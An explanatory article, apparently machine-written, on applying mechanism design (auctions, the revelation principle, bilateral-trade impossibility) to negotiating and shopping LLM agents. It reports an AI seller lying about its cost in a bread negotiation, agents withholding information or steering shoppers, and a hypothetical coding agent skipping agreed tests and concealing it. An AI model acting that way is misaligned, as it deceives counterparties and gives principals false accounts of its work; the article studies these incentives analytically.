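# Mechanism design for interacting LLM agents: why the classical problems arise in production

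## LLM agents and the basics of mechanism design

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for participants who have their own aims and know things the rule-writer does not. Its usual subjects are auctions, voting procedures and procurement contracts. Leonid Hurwicz began the field in 1960, and he, Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson shared the 2007 Nobel Prize in economics for it. The participants they studied were people and firms, but some participants are now LLM agents. These are programs in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, chooses actions such as messages, offers or payments to pursue a goal someone has set.

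In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 haggled over a loaf of white bread. The buyer could pay up to $2.64, the seller could accept as little as $1.32, and neither knew the other's limit. The buyer opened at $1.50 and the seller at $3.20. In the second round the buyer went up to $1.75, while the seller came down to $2.85 and said that $1.50 barely covered the flour and the time, although $1.50 was 18 cents above its limit. In the fourth round the seller wrote "I can't go below $2.30", and the deal closed there. That price was 34 cents below the buyer's limit and 98 cents above the seller's. Another model, acting as judge, gave the seller 0 out of 4 for honesty. This dishonesty was not a malfunction, because under those rules a seller that admits its limit is $1.32 can expect to be paid little more than that.

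An agent like this learns whom it serves from its system prompt, which the operator places before the conversation and the other side does not see. The bread seller's prompt contained a role, an item, a persona, a reservation price (the lowest price a seller will accept, or the highest a buyer will pay) and what the seller knew about the buyer's limit. It also instructed the seller to write a few sentences of private strategy before each public message. Prompts in other experiments explicitly require secrecy. In *From Chats to Markets* (2026), the buyer's prompt marks the top price as "confidential; never reveal it", and the prompt in *TERMS-Bench* (2026) forbids the agent to reveal private information or accept a price beyond its limit.

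Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) went further by using agents that represented real people. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and in what style they wanted to bargain. Their answers shaped the system prompts for their agents, which then struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total without consulting them again. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The prompt is therefore an incomplete description of what the principal wants, where the principal is the person, company or supervising program the agent acts for. The theory assumes that each participant knows its own preferences exactly, which holds for an LLM agent only to the extent that its prompt is complete.

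### What a mechanism is

*Mechanism Design Theory* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2007) recounts that Hurwicz defined a mechanism as a communication system in which participants send messages and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages. Most of the mathematics concerns a special case, the direct mechanism, in which each participant's message is a report of what it privately knows.

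*A Primer on Strategic Games* (2011) sets this case out as follows. There are n participants. Participant i has a type θᵢ, which is whatever it knows and the designer does not, such as its value for an object, its costs or its skill. The designer is whoever sets the rules: a platform, the authors of a protocol, a company's engineers. Each participant sends a report θ′ᵢ, which may be true or false. A decision rule f turns the full set of reports θ′ into a decision, for instance who gets the object. A transfer rule t turns the same reports into a payment tᵢ for each participant, positive if the participant receives money and negative if it pays. Participant i's payoff is then

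uᵢ = vᵢ(f(θ′), θᵢ) + tᵢ(θ′),

the value of the decision to someone of its true type, plus the transfer. The reports alone settle the decision and the payments, while the true type settles what the decision is worth. A participant can gain from lying only because those are two different things.

The bread deal fits the general definition. In each round both agents named a price, and if the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. The buyer's payoff was 2.64 − 2.30 = $0.34. For the seller, giving up the loaf counts as −1.32 and the transfer as +2.30, for a payoff of $0.98. The rule doesn't use the chat, so the remark about flour could matter only by changing the other agent's next price.

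Economists judge mechanisms by a handful of properties. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no participant gains by deviating alone: where every other driver keeps right, no driver gains by keeping left. A mechanism is incentive compatible if honest reporting is an equilibrium. Suppose a platform pays two inspection agents a bonus whenever their reports on the same shipment agree; if one reports what it saw, the other does best to do the same. A mechanism is strategy-proof if honest reporting is a best choice whatever the others do, as in a majority vote between two options, where voting for the option one likes less can only hurt. The inspectors' bonus fails this stricter test, because an inspector whose partner always writes "undamaged" earns the bonus by writing "undamaged" too. (Usage varies. Hurwicz, and *A Primer* after him, kept the words "incentive compatible" for the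 stricter property.)

An outcome is individually rational if it leaves no participant worse off than staying out. The bread buyer, for example, gains 34 cents by trading. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) tests whether agents follow this condition, under which a buyer must reject every price above its limit and a seller every price below its own. An outcome is efficient when welfare, the sum of all participants' gains, is as high as possible. A loaf worth $2.64 to the buyer and $1.32 to the seller should therefore be sold, whatever the price, because the price only divides the gain. Budget balance means that the transfers add up to zero, as when the seller receives exactly the $2.30 that the buyer pays and the platform neither adds nor keeps any money.

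It is hard to have all of these at once. In an example from *A Primer*, three residents must decide whether to build a bridge that costs 30. If their reported values add up to at least 30, the bridge is built and each pays 10. Their true values are 4, 3 and 22, or 29 in all, so they should not build it. But the third resident can report 30 and force the bridge through, gaining 12 while the neighbours lose 6 and 7. One remedy is to charge each participant extra for the loss its report causes the others, as the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction does. Exaggerating would then cost the third resident 13, one more than it gains. But honest residents can owe this charge too. When the neighbours report 4 and 3, each tips the decision against a bridge that the other two residents, taken together, would have wanted, so they owe 5 and 6. The group pays 11 and gets no bridge. Returning the 11 to the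 residents would restore the incentive to misreport, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes. *Efficiency and Budget Balance in General Quasi-linear Domains* (2016) cites a general proof by Green and Laffont (1979) that, when participants care about value plus money and their values can be anything, no strategy-proof and efficient mechanism balances its budget.

### The second-price auction

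In 1961, William Vickrey described an auction in which a bidder loses nothing by being honest. Everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose three agents bid for an hour on a fast computer, and the hour is worth 10 to A, 7 to B and 4 to C. If all three bid their values, A wins, pays 7 and gains 3, while B and C neither pay nor gain anything. Now suppose one of them misreports its value while the other two stay honest.

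| Bidder and value | Bid instead | Result | Gain | Gain if honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 10 | anything else above 7 | still wins, still pays 7 | 3 | 3 |
| A, 10 | below 7 | B wins | 0 | 3 |
| B, 7 | anything else below 10 | still loses | 0 | 0 |
| B, 7 | above 10 | wins, pays 10 | −3 | 0 |
| C, 4 | anything else below 10 | still loses | 0 | 0 |
| C, 4 | above 10 | wins, pays 10 | −6 | 0 |

An exact tie leads to one of the results in the table, depending on how the auctioneer breaks it. A dishonest bid does no better than an honest one in any row, so honest bidding is an equilibrium.

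The auction is also strategy-proof, meaning that an honest bid is a bidder's best choice whether or not the others bid honestly. Let v be the bidder's value for the object and m the highest bid among the others. If v is above m, an honest bid wins and gains v − m, as does any other winning bid, while a losing bid gains zero. If v is below m, an honest bid loses and gains zero, while a winning bid would pay m, which is more than the object is worth to the bidder. If v equals m, winning and losing both gain zero. A bidder gains nothing by bidding anything other than v, because the bid determines whether the bidder wins but not the price the bidder would pay. When everyone bids honestly, the auction is efficient, since the object goes to whoever values it most. It is also individually rational, since no honest bidder can make a loss.

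In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid. If A bids 10, it wins and gains nothing. A bid of 7.01 would gain 2.99, but to choose that number A must know what B will bid. *Contextually Private Mechanisms* (2021) gives the equilibrium for a simple case in which two bidders' values are drawn independently and uniformly from the same range. Each bids half its value. For example, suppose the range is 0 to 10 and a bidder's value is 6. Against a rival that bids half its value, a bid of 3 wins 60% of the time and gains 3, for an average gain of 1.80. A bid of 4 wins 80% of the time but gains only 2, for an average of 1.60. A bid of 2 also averages 1.60.

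On average, a second-price auction earns the seller as much as a first-price auction, because bidders in the first-price auction bid less than their values. In the two-bidder case, both formats bring in about 3.33. Vickrey already knew of such equivalences, and Myerson proved in 1981 that they hold much more widely, provided that bidders are risk-neutral, their values are independent, and the object goes to whoever values it most.

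The two auction formats, though, require very different system prompts. A second-price bidder needs its value and the instruction to bid it. A first-price bidder needs its value and assumptions about how many rivals it has, what the object is worth to them and how they bid. Half its value is the right bid only if those assumptions are correct.

### The revelation principle

The revelation principle lets a designer who wants honest reports in some other setting search only among direct mechanisms, rather than through every haggling protocol, ballot and auction format. It states that for any equilibrium of any mechanism, some direct mechanism produces the same outcome with honest reporting as an equilibrium. Allan Gibbard gave the first version in 1973, and Myerson developed the most general one in papers from 1979 onwards.

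The proof starts with an equilibrium of any mechanism, in which a participant of type t sends the message m(t). A new mechanism asks each participant for its type and, if the participant reports t′, sends m(t′) to the old mechanism on its behalf. A participant of type t that reports t′ therefore gets exactly what it would have got by sending m(t′) in the old mechanism. In the equilibrium, no message was better for it than m(t), so it does no better by reporting t′ than by reporting t.

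In the two-bidder auction, this means the auctioneer does the shading by asking each bidder for its value and bidding half of it on the bidder's behalf. Honest reporting is now an equilibrium, but the mechanism is not strategy-proof, because a bidder who knew that its rival would report a very low value would do better to report a low one too.

The revelation principle has perhaps been most useful in impossibility proofs. If no direct mechanism with honest reporting achieves a goal, then no mechanism does, even one with many rounds of offers and counter-offers. Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite used the principle this way in 1983 to show that no voluntary mechanism can achieve every worthwhile trade between a buyer and a seller whose price limits are private.

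This result carries over to LLM agents only to the extent that they meet the proof's assumptions, chiefly that participants are in equilibrium, each sending the message that serves it best. An agent that bluffs out of habit or reveals its limit because its training rewarded candour violates this assumption. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that all the off-the-shelf models they tested departed substantially from game-theoretic equilibria. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026) adds a condition that textbooks often leave unstated, which is that each participant's equilibrium message must depend only on its own type. When messages also depend on other participants' types, as they may among agents that have learned one another's limits, honesty in the new mechanism needs a separate proof and sometimes fails.

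The revelation principle also requires that reporting take little effort. *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) describes a game in which two players each hold a long string of bits and want to know whether the strings begin alike. Sending the opening bits to a mediator is worthwhile, but sending the whole string takes more effort than the answer is worth, so a full and honest report is never an equilibrium. An agent whose type is the contents of its client's mailbox faces much the same problem. Even when full reporting is practical, the principle does not guarantee that the honest mechanism will be "simple, fast or computable" (*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, 2026).

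The proof assumes that each participant reports once, without seeing the others' reports. *Contextually Private Mechanisms* points out that when participants answer a series of questions instead, their incentives to tell the truth can change, even under a strategy-proof rule. This seems a serious caveat for LLM agents, which naturally interact through conversation.

Finally, the principle guarantees that an honest equilibrium exists, but the mechanism may have others. The two inspection agents are in equilibrium when both report what they saw, and also when both write "undamaged" every time without looking. Maskin worked out in 1977 which goals a designer can reach in every equilibrium of a mechanism, and the study of that question became a branch of the field called implementation theory.

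### Where strategy-proofness runs out

The second-price auction makes honesty the safe choice, but Gibbard in 1973 and Satterthwaite in 1975 showed that a designer cannot always do this. If there are at least three possible outcomes, each of which can occur, and participants may rank them in any order, the only strategy-proof rule is dictatorship, in which one participant, named in advance, always gets its favourite. Every other rule sometimes rewards a false report. For example, if three departments' agents vote on suppliers X, Y and Z, an agent whose favourite, Z, has no chance will sometimes do better by voting for Y to keep X out.

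Designers usually get around the theorem by dropping its condition that participants may rank outcomes in any order. In an auction, for example, a bidder prefers paying less to paying more and does not care which rival wins. Payments in money work because of this restriction. Novikov describes another restriction, which helps when no money can change hands. The outcome is a point on a line, and each participant has an ideal point and likes the outcome less the further it lies from that point. Suppose three agents must settle on a shared budget and their ideals are 10, 20 and 60. If the rule takes the average, honest reports give 30, but the third agent can get exactly 60 by reporting 150. If the rule takes the median, the result is 20, and the third agent cannot raise it by exaggerating. An agent whose ideal is above or below the median can move it only by reporting a point on the other side,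 which moves the outcome further from its ideal.

A designer can also require only that honesty be an equilibrium, a weaker condition that much of the field adopted after 1975. The drawback is that each participant's honesty then depends on what it expects the others to do.

### Hidden facts and hidden actions

The problems so far all come from facts that a participant knew before the deal. When such facts decide who takes part or who gets which job, economists call it adverse selection. Suppose a company pays outside providers a flat fee per task for the use of their coding agents, and only the providers know how good their agents are. The fee is too low for the providers with the best and most expensive agents, so they decline, and the company has to choose from the rest.

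Moral hazard arises when one party to an agreement can't observe what the other does after making it. For example, a coding agent wins a job, skips the tests it agreed to run, and delivers a file that looks the same whether or not the tests were run. Questioning the agent beforehand would not have helped, because it had not yet done anything to hide.

Adverse selection and moral hazard need different remedies. To counter adverse selection, a designer offers a choice of terms that gives participants of different types a reason to sort themselves, such as a low fee with no conditions or a high fee that the provider must repay if the code fails. To counter moral hazard, the designer ties payment to something observable that depends on the hidden action. Myerson's general version of the revelation principle covers both problems together. Participants report their types, the mechanism recommends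 an action to each, and the transfers must make it worthwhile both to report honestly and to follow the recommendation. For the coding agent, the mechanism could hold back part of the fee until the client has run the tests itself.

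## How to tell whether a system of agents is a mechanism-design problem

A system of agents is a mechanism-design problem when four conditions hold: the parties' aims differ, each party knows something the others do not, the outcome depends on what several of them say or do, and someone can set the rules. Many systems with several agents do not need a mechanism. Hidden actions count as private knowledge. For example, only the provider of a coding agent can tell that the agent skipped the tests. A client that withholds part of the agent's fee until the client has run the tests is using a mechanism.

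If any one condition is missing, simpler methods will do. Parties that all want the same thing only have to coordinate, and none of them has a reason to lie. If all the relevant facts are in a shared database, the designer can work out the best outcome without asking anyone. An agent buying a ticket at a posted fare, on a train with empty seats, faces an ordinary choice because what other passengers' agents write doesn't affect what it gets. If nobody can set the rules, there is no mechanism to design, though an agent's owner may want advice on how to play.

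Agent markets may not have a rule-setter. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) classify agent economies partly by whether they were designed or emerged on their own, and they expect the current course to lead to an emergent one. Even in an emergent economy, a company may own a point that most deals pass through, such as a marketplace, checkout or payment network, and it can set rules there.

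Three common kinds of agent meet all four conditions:

| | Negotiating agents | Recommending agents | Trading agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A buyer's agent and a supplier's agent settle an order | A shop's assistant picks one of several sellers' products for a shopper | Companies' agents bid for computing time |
| Players | Buyer and supplier | Shopper, sellers and the shop | Bidders and the seller of the time |
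| Private information | Each side's price limit and how badly it needs the deal | The shopper's tastes and budget, each product's real quality, the shop's margins | What the time is worth to each bidder |
| Messages | Offers, counter-offers, acceptance | The shopper's request, product descriptions, the recommendation | Bids |
| Outcome | A deal on some terms, or none | Which product the shopper buys, if any | Who gets the time |
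| Transfers | The price | The price, plus any commission or advertising fee | Payments from the winners |
| Designer | A platform or a protocol's authors | The shop | The operator of the auction |

In the recommending column, the shop is both a player and the designer. Auctioneers often have a stake in their own auctions too, but bidders can read the rules, while shoppers can rarely see how an assistant ranks products. In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, the economist David Rothschild describes the agents that businesses put on their websites as aligned with the business, "not the consumer they purport to represent".

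A company that processes invoices with three agents in a fixed order could have a system that fails the test. The first agent copies out the amounts, the second compares them with the purchase orders, and the third drafts the ledger entry. All three can open the same files, and their prompts state the same goal, a correct ledger. The copying agent may misread a 7 as a 1, but it gains nothing by doing so. A better model or a second reading might therefore help, but a bonus or penalty would not. The system would pass the test if an outside vendor supplied the copying agent and charged per invoice. The vendor would then profit from speed, and it would know how carefully its agent reads, while the company would not. Separate performance scores can also give agents conflicting goals, even inside one company.

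### Writing the problem down

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) defines the problem in a form that an engineer can test. Each agent a₁ to aₙ is an LLM whose system prompt contains a private valuation vᵢ, which assigns a number to every possible outcome. The agents exchange messages under a protocol Π, which fixes the permitted kinds of message (offer, counter-offer, accept, reject, disclose), the order of turns and when the exchange ends. The result is an outcome ô, which may be a failure to agree. In mechanism-design terms, vᵢ is the agent's type and Π is the mechanism.

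Two of their measures apply to almost any such system. The efficiency ratio compares the welfare that the agents achieved with the most they could have achieved:

Eff(ô) = Σᵢ vᵢ(ô) / Σᵢ vᵢ(o*),

where o* is the outcome with the largest total. Individual rationality requires vᵢ(ô) ≥ vᵢ(no deal) for every agent.

In one of their tasks, two agents divide 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. The first agent values a unit of A at 2 and a unit of B at 1, and the second agent's values are reversed. The best division gives all of A to the first and all of B to the second, for a total of 400. If they split both goods evenly, each gets 50 × 2 + 50 × 1 = 150, for a total of 300. Both are better off than with no deal, so the even split is individually rational, but it wastes a quarter of the possible welfare.

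Albayaydh and Zhao ran versions of this task with two small models from Meta, 30 times in each condition. When the agents chatted freely, the deals they reached averaged 75% and 76% efficiency, about what the even split earns in the basic version. When they had to send offers in a fixed format, the averages were 76% and 84%. Both models are far weaker than the best now available, so these figures are a poor guide to current agents, but the same method can be used with any model.

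The efficiency ratio doesn't measure how the gain is split, so the bread deal scores 100% even though the seller took most of it. Using the ratio also assumes that the numbers in the prompts accurately describe what the parties want.

### What the agent protocols leave open

Albayaydh and Zhao's protocol Π extends A2A, the Agent2Agent protocol that Google announced in April 2025. Under A2A, each agent publishes an "Agent Card" with its skills and address so that other agents can find it, give it a task and exchange messages with it. Each task moves through fixed states such as "submitted", "working" and "completed". The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. Both standards specify how messages are sent and formatted. A seller whose lowest acceptable price is $1.32 can send a valid offer of either $2.30 or $1.40, but neither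 standard gives it a reason to choose one over the other or makes it likely that the agents will find the best deal.

Developers can add their own rules to A2A, which has allowed extensions since version 1.0.1 in May 2026. But none of the four official example extensions deals with governance, according to *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026). IBM's Agent Communication Protocol comes closer to supporting bargaining, with separate message types for proposing, accepting, rejecting and countering, but these don't give agents an incentive to be honest.

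The payment protocols have a similar limit. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) has the parties sign "mandates", cryptographic records of the shopper's intent, the cart and the payment. OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol standardises the steps of a checkout. *From Product-Centred Retrieval to Experience-Led Commerce* (2026) points out that both make it clearer who authorised a purchase, but neither covers whether the delivered product matches its description. A signed mandate can prove that a shopper agreed to pay $400 for a laptop, but it does not reduce adverse selection if the seller knew that the battery was worn out and the shopper's agent did not.

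Irene Aldridge's survey of trading rules, *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, calls allocation the missing layer because no protocol settles who gets a resource when many agents want it. MCP lets an agent reach a resource, and x402, a Coinbase standard from May 2025, lets it pay in stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies tied to an ordinary currency. ERC-8004, a draft standard from August 2025, would let others check the agent's identity and record.

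Suppose a shop releases ten pairs of headphones and fifty agents are ready to pay the listed price. Even if every protocol above works perfectly, the headphones will go to the ten fastest agents, under a rule that perhaps nobody chose deliberately. Aldridge describes a similar race on stock exchanges, where trading firms bought ever faster connections, largely to avoid losing to one another, and ordinary investors bore the expense through worse prices.

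Aldridge has a stake in this claim, since the survey goes on to present Aldridge's own matching method. "Missing" may also be too strong, because shops and exchanges already decide who gets what, whichever protocol carries the messages. Agent commerce lacks a shared standard for making these decisions, so each operator writes its own mechanism, often without thinking of it as one.

### What is live in late 2026

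AI sales assistants are in wide use. Wahba (2026) reports in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* that Home Depot extended its assistant, Magic Apron, to all its stores in August 2026 after a limited trial. The consulting firm Kearney credits Amazon's assistant with $12 billion in additional sales in 2025, about 2% of the company's business. Walmart found that users of its Sparky assistant spend 35% more per order than its average customer, though bigger spenders may simply be more likely to use it. These assistants mostly talk to people, but they still pass the four-part test because it does not require an LLM on both sides.

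Agents have only just become able to pay for things. On November 13, 2026, OpenAI launched a wallet that lets ChatGPT's agents buy things without seeing the user's card details. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), it is available at first only to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States, and every purchase requires a security check. Wahba describes agents that pay within limits the customer sets, but the wallet doesn't seem to offer this yet, since OpenAI expects users to delegate purchases in this way "eventually", according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026).

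OpenAI's earlier attempt, Instant Checkout, illustrates individual rationality. It charged merchants 4% of each sale, which they considered too expensive, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reports that the service struggled, and that when Visa and OpenAI announced their partnership in June 2026, they did not yet know what it would look like to users. Visa sets some of the rules of the new arrangement, and lists spending limits, restrictions on merchant types and approval requirements among the controls it enforces.

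The evidence is weaker for deals with agents on both sides. Anthropic's Project Deal was only a pilot. Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports production deployments in several industries, but an organisation can support a standard without using it to bargain, and a production deployment may only pass tasks between one company's own programs. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now governs A2A, says the protocol's partners include direct competitors, so at least some of the users have differing aims. Albayaydh and Zhao cite PayPal's merchant-facing workflows as an example of agents negotiating and transacting. They also mention organisations that are building agent-to-agent negotiation into procurement, but that is weak evidence that automated bargaining with suppliers is in regular use.

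Wahba cites a Bain analysis in which AI assistants account for less than 1% of retailers' web traffic, and while 54% of adults have used AI for some shopping task, only 23% trust it to handle transactions. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) reports that retailers are already setting rules for outside agents, and that Amazon blocks them. For a shopper with a personal agent, a retailer's decision about which agents may take part probably matters more than anything in A2A.

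### Whose payoff counts

A system can pass the test and still fit the theory badly. The theory assumes that each participant has a payoff and acts on it. An LLM agent's payoff could be its principal's, the goal in its prompt, or whatever its training rewarded.

Suppose the bread buyer wants its agent to bargain harder, so it writes a limit of $1.80 into the agent's prompt instead of its true limit of $2.64. For the same reason, the seller writes $2.30 instead of $1.32. No price satisfies both written limits, so the agents don't make a deal. This outcome is efficient if we judge it by the limits in the prompts, but a trade would have given the principals a combined gain of $1.32, the difference between their true limits.

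*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes this kind of situation as a two-stage game in which people choose their agents' preferences and the agents then bargain. Principals have always had a reason to send a delegate who is less eager for a deal than they are, but they have limited control over what a human delegate wants. In theory, they could give an AI agent any preferences, and Hadfield and Koh warn that this could lead to a race to the bottom that destroys the gains from trade. A designer who cares about welfare should therefore measure it by the principals' own values. Researchers can do this easily in an experiment because they assigned those values, but it is hard in production, where the prompt may be the only record of them.

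Payments raise the same difficulty. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues) observes that AI agents get no utility from money. A $5 penalty can still influence an agent that was prompted to count money or whose training happened to reward thrift. Otherwise, the penalty works through the owner, who loses $5 and may rewrite the prompt or switch models. A designer would do well to charge the owner and also state the charge in the agent's instructions.

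Training is the part that the principal controls least. Hadfield and Koh grant that developers build AI systems to optimise, which is also how economic models describe people. But because training methods leave the resulting goals opaque, they write, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". A developer can't specify the right reward for every situation, just as the parties to a contract can't provide for every contingency. In one experiment they cite, a model trained to write insecure code also advised a user with marital trouble to hire an assassin. But in another study they cite, language models' choices were consistent with maximising expected utility, though they also cite work that disputes that these preferences are stable.

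Small departures from the textbook model can matter more in a market than in a single agent. According to Hadfield and Koh, agents' purchasing mistakes don't distort prices if the market is large and the mistakes are independent and average to zero. But if many agents favor the same marketplace, prices stop reflecting what people want.

A 1993 experiment by Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder is more encouraging. They let programs bid at random in an auction with many buyers and sellers, forbidding only trades at a loss. The programs captured nearly as much of the possible gain as human traders did. Good rules can evidently make up for many poor decisions by traders. Aldridge cautions that random traders err independently, while agents that run on the same model may all make the same mistake.

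### Whether a model has a type

Mechanism design also assumes that a participant's type is fixed before the mechanism starts. An LLM can rank the same two outcomes in opposite orders under different prompts, so it may not have a type. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026) offers a proof that the VCG auction fails for such agents because they have no single true valuation to report.

Guo's proof gets the sign of the VCG charge wrong, so its formula pays participants for the losses their reports cause others. In the earlier auction for computer time, B could outbid A, win the hour and also receive 10. Any participant would overbid under that rule, whatever its prompt. With the correct sign, the auction remains strategy-proof under any prompt that stays fixed.

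The problem is more serious when preferences change during the exchange. An LLM reads the other side's messages in the same stream of text as its own instructions, so a persuasive message might change its preferences as well as its beliefs. A report of its preferences that was honest in the first round could then be false by the fifth. Hadfield and Koh list preferences that change during a game among the ways AI agents may differ from people. A single sealed bid gives preferences much less opportunity to change than a long negotiation.

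Guo's estimates suggest that such reversals are uncommon, at least in simple games. Across 500 game instances, four models from 2023 and 2024 departed from the best available play 11% to 19% of the time through ordinary errors. Prompt changes that reversed a preference accounted for another 1.5% to 3%. Both rates may differ in newer models.

Guo's example of a compliance assistant also suggests a practical answer, which is to treat the organisations using the model, rather than the model itself, as the players. An institution, its regulators and its auditors all question the same assistant. The institution wants lenient readings of the rules, the regulators want strict ones, and the auditors want reproducible ones. Each organisation has a type in the ordinary sense, and the model with its prompt imperfectly represents whichever of them is using it.

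### Cheap reports and honest ones

If the type belongs to the principal, what matters is how well the agent can learn and report it. Shahidi and colleagues argue that AI agents make it easy to find out what people want, and that this makes practical some market designs that until now have worked mainly in theory.

Their main example is deferred acceptance, a matching procedure that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. In a job market, each applicant proposes to their favourite employer. Each employer provisionally keeps the best applicants it has heard from and rejects the rest, who then propose to their next choice. This repeats until nobody has a proposal left to make. At the end, no applicant and employer would both prefer each other to their current match. The side that proposes, here the applicants, can't gain by misreporting their preferences.

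The procedure needs full rankings, though, and few people will rank a thousand employers. Platforms such as Upwork and Tinder rely on simpler recommendations instead. An agent could work out a ranking from a paragraph about what its user wants, and it could notice preferences the user never mentioned. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of a home buyer who keeps favouring houses with large windows near parks.

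Much of Hadfield and Koh's criticism doesn't apply to this argument, which doesn't require models to have stable preferences of their own. But it does require agents to represent their principals accurately, and Shahidi and colleagues accept that people cannot fully state what they want and that agents misread what they do state. They expect agents to do better for home sellers, who mostly care about price and speed, than for buyers, who may care about dozens of things.

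Visa's test in autumn 2026 suggests that the problem is serious even for small purchases. According to Wahba, 22 shopping agents each made 15 trips to buy a television, a laptop or a hair appliance, and only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misunderstood what the shopper wanted or did not ask about it, for instance whether the television had to work for gaming. Rothschild argues that people often have only a vague idea of what they want, and that agents should be compared with what people would have managed alone. But vagueness doesn't excuse an agent's failure to ask, and Wahba gives no figure for how shoppers would have done alone in Visa's test.

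Aldridge doubts that even agents can easily produce full rankings, and proposes that they report a few weights instead, such as how much the user cares about price, battery life and sound quality. These weights are easy to produce but lose information. For example, they can't represent that someone wants a long battery life only if the headphones are also light.

Making preferences easier to elicit also does not by itself make reports honest. An agent that has its user's true ranking can submit a different one whenever the mechanism rewards that, and Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to withhold information to get better prices. It also matters who supplies the agent. They distinguish agents that users bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its customers and may use to steer them. The more such an agent learns about what a shopper would pay, the more easily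 the platform can charge that much.

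## Negotiation between agents with private price limits

Two agents negotiating a price each hide their limit, so they sometimes miss a deal that would have helped both. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proved that no set of rules can fully prevent this.

Their theorem concerns one seller, one buyer and one object. The seller's cost and the buyer's value are independent, and each can fall anywhere in some interval. The two intervals overlap, so a trader may not know in advance whether there is a deal worth making. Both traders are risk-neutral, and each knows its own limit but only the probability distribution of the other's. Under these conditions, no mechanism can be incentive compatible, individually rational and efficient unless an outsider adds money. Individual rationality here requires only that neither trader expects to lose once it knows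 its own limit. By the revelation principle, the result applies to the equilibria of any bargaining procedure, including a long chat.

The proof calculates how much each trader must gain to stay honest, then compares the total with the gains from trade. Suppose the buyer's value v and the seller's cost c are both uniform between 0 and 1. An efficient mechanism trades whenever v is above c, so a buyer with value v trades with probability v. This buyer could imitate one whose value is 0.01 lower. It would get the same deals at the same prices, and each deal would be worth 0.01 more to it than to the buyer it imitates. To keep buyers honest, their expected gain must therefore rise with their value at a rate equal to their probability of trading. A buyer with value v must then expect to gain at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. By the same reasoning, the seller must gain at least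 1/6 on average. Together they need 1/3. Since v exceeds c half the time, and then by an average of 1/3, trade creates only 1/6 on average, and an outsider would have to pay the other 1/6.

In the experiments of Miceli-Barone and colleagues, the bread seller's limit always lay between $1.20 and $2.35, and the buyer's between $2.35 and $3.50. A fixed price of $2.35 would suit every possible pair, so the theorem, which requires the two intervals to overlap, does not apply. Their five models reached a deal in at least 97.5% of trials under every condition, but the fixed price would have produced a deal in every trial.

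### The standard case in numbers

Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson studied a single round of the rule from the bread deal, in which the traders name prices simultaneously and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's bid is at least the seller's ask. When both limits are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, in one equilibrium a seller with limit c asks 2c/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with limit v bids 2v/3 + 1/12.

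For example, a seller with a cost of 0.4 asks for about 0.52. A buyer with a value of 0.8 bids 0.62, and they trade at 0.57. A buyer with a value of 0.6 bids only 0.48, so they don't trade, although any price between 0.4 and 0.6 would have left both better off.

Setting the bid equal to the ask shows that the two trade only if v exceeds c by at least 1/4. The difference d = v − c has density 1 − d for d between 0 and 1, so the average gain is

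∫ d(1 − d) dd, from d = 1/4 to d = 1, which equals 9/64, or about 0.141.

This is 84% of the maximum possible, 1/6. The traders miss 44% of the worthwhile deals, but those are the deals with the least to gain. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that, for these uniformly distributed limits, no voluntary mechanism without a subsidy has an equilibrium that does better.

A fixed price of 1/2 comes fairly close. The buyer and seller trade when the cost is below 1/2 and the value is above it, which happens a quarter of the time and yields an average gain of 1/2. The expected gain is therefore 1/8, or 75% of the maximum, and the rule is strategy-proof. Total gains are much lower when a platform sets the rules to maximize its own profit. According to Myerson and Satterthwaite, the platform's most profitable mechanism allows a trade only if the value exceeds the cost by at least 1/2. This halves the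 maximum expected gain to 1/12, and the platform keeps half of that.

### What an honest agent gives away

The 84% figure assumes that both traders exaggerate by the equilibrium amount. An LLM agent might instead bid its true limit. The table compares some cases under the same split-the-difference rule. The shading seller asks its equilibrium price but never less than its cost.

| Behaviour | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average gain | Share of possible welfare |
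|---|---|---|---|
| Both name their true limits | 0.083 | 0.083 | 100% |
| Both shade, as in equilibrium | 0.070 | 0.070 | 84% |
| Honest buyer, shading seller | 0.052 | 0.107 | 95% |
| Buyer reveals its limit first, then bids it | 0 | 0.167 | 100% |

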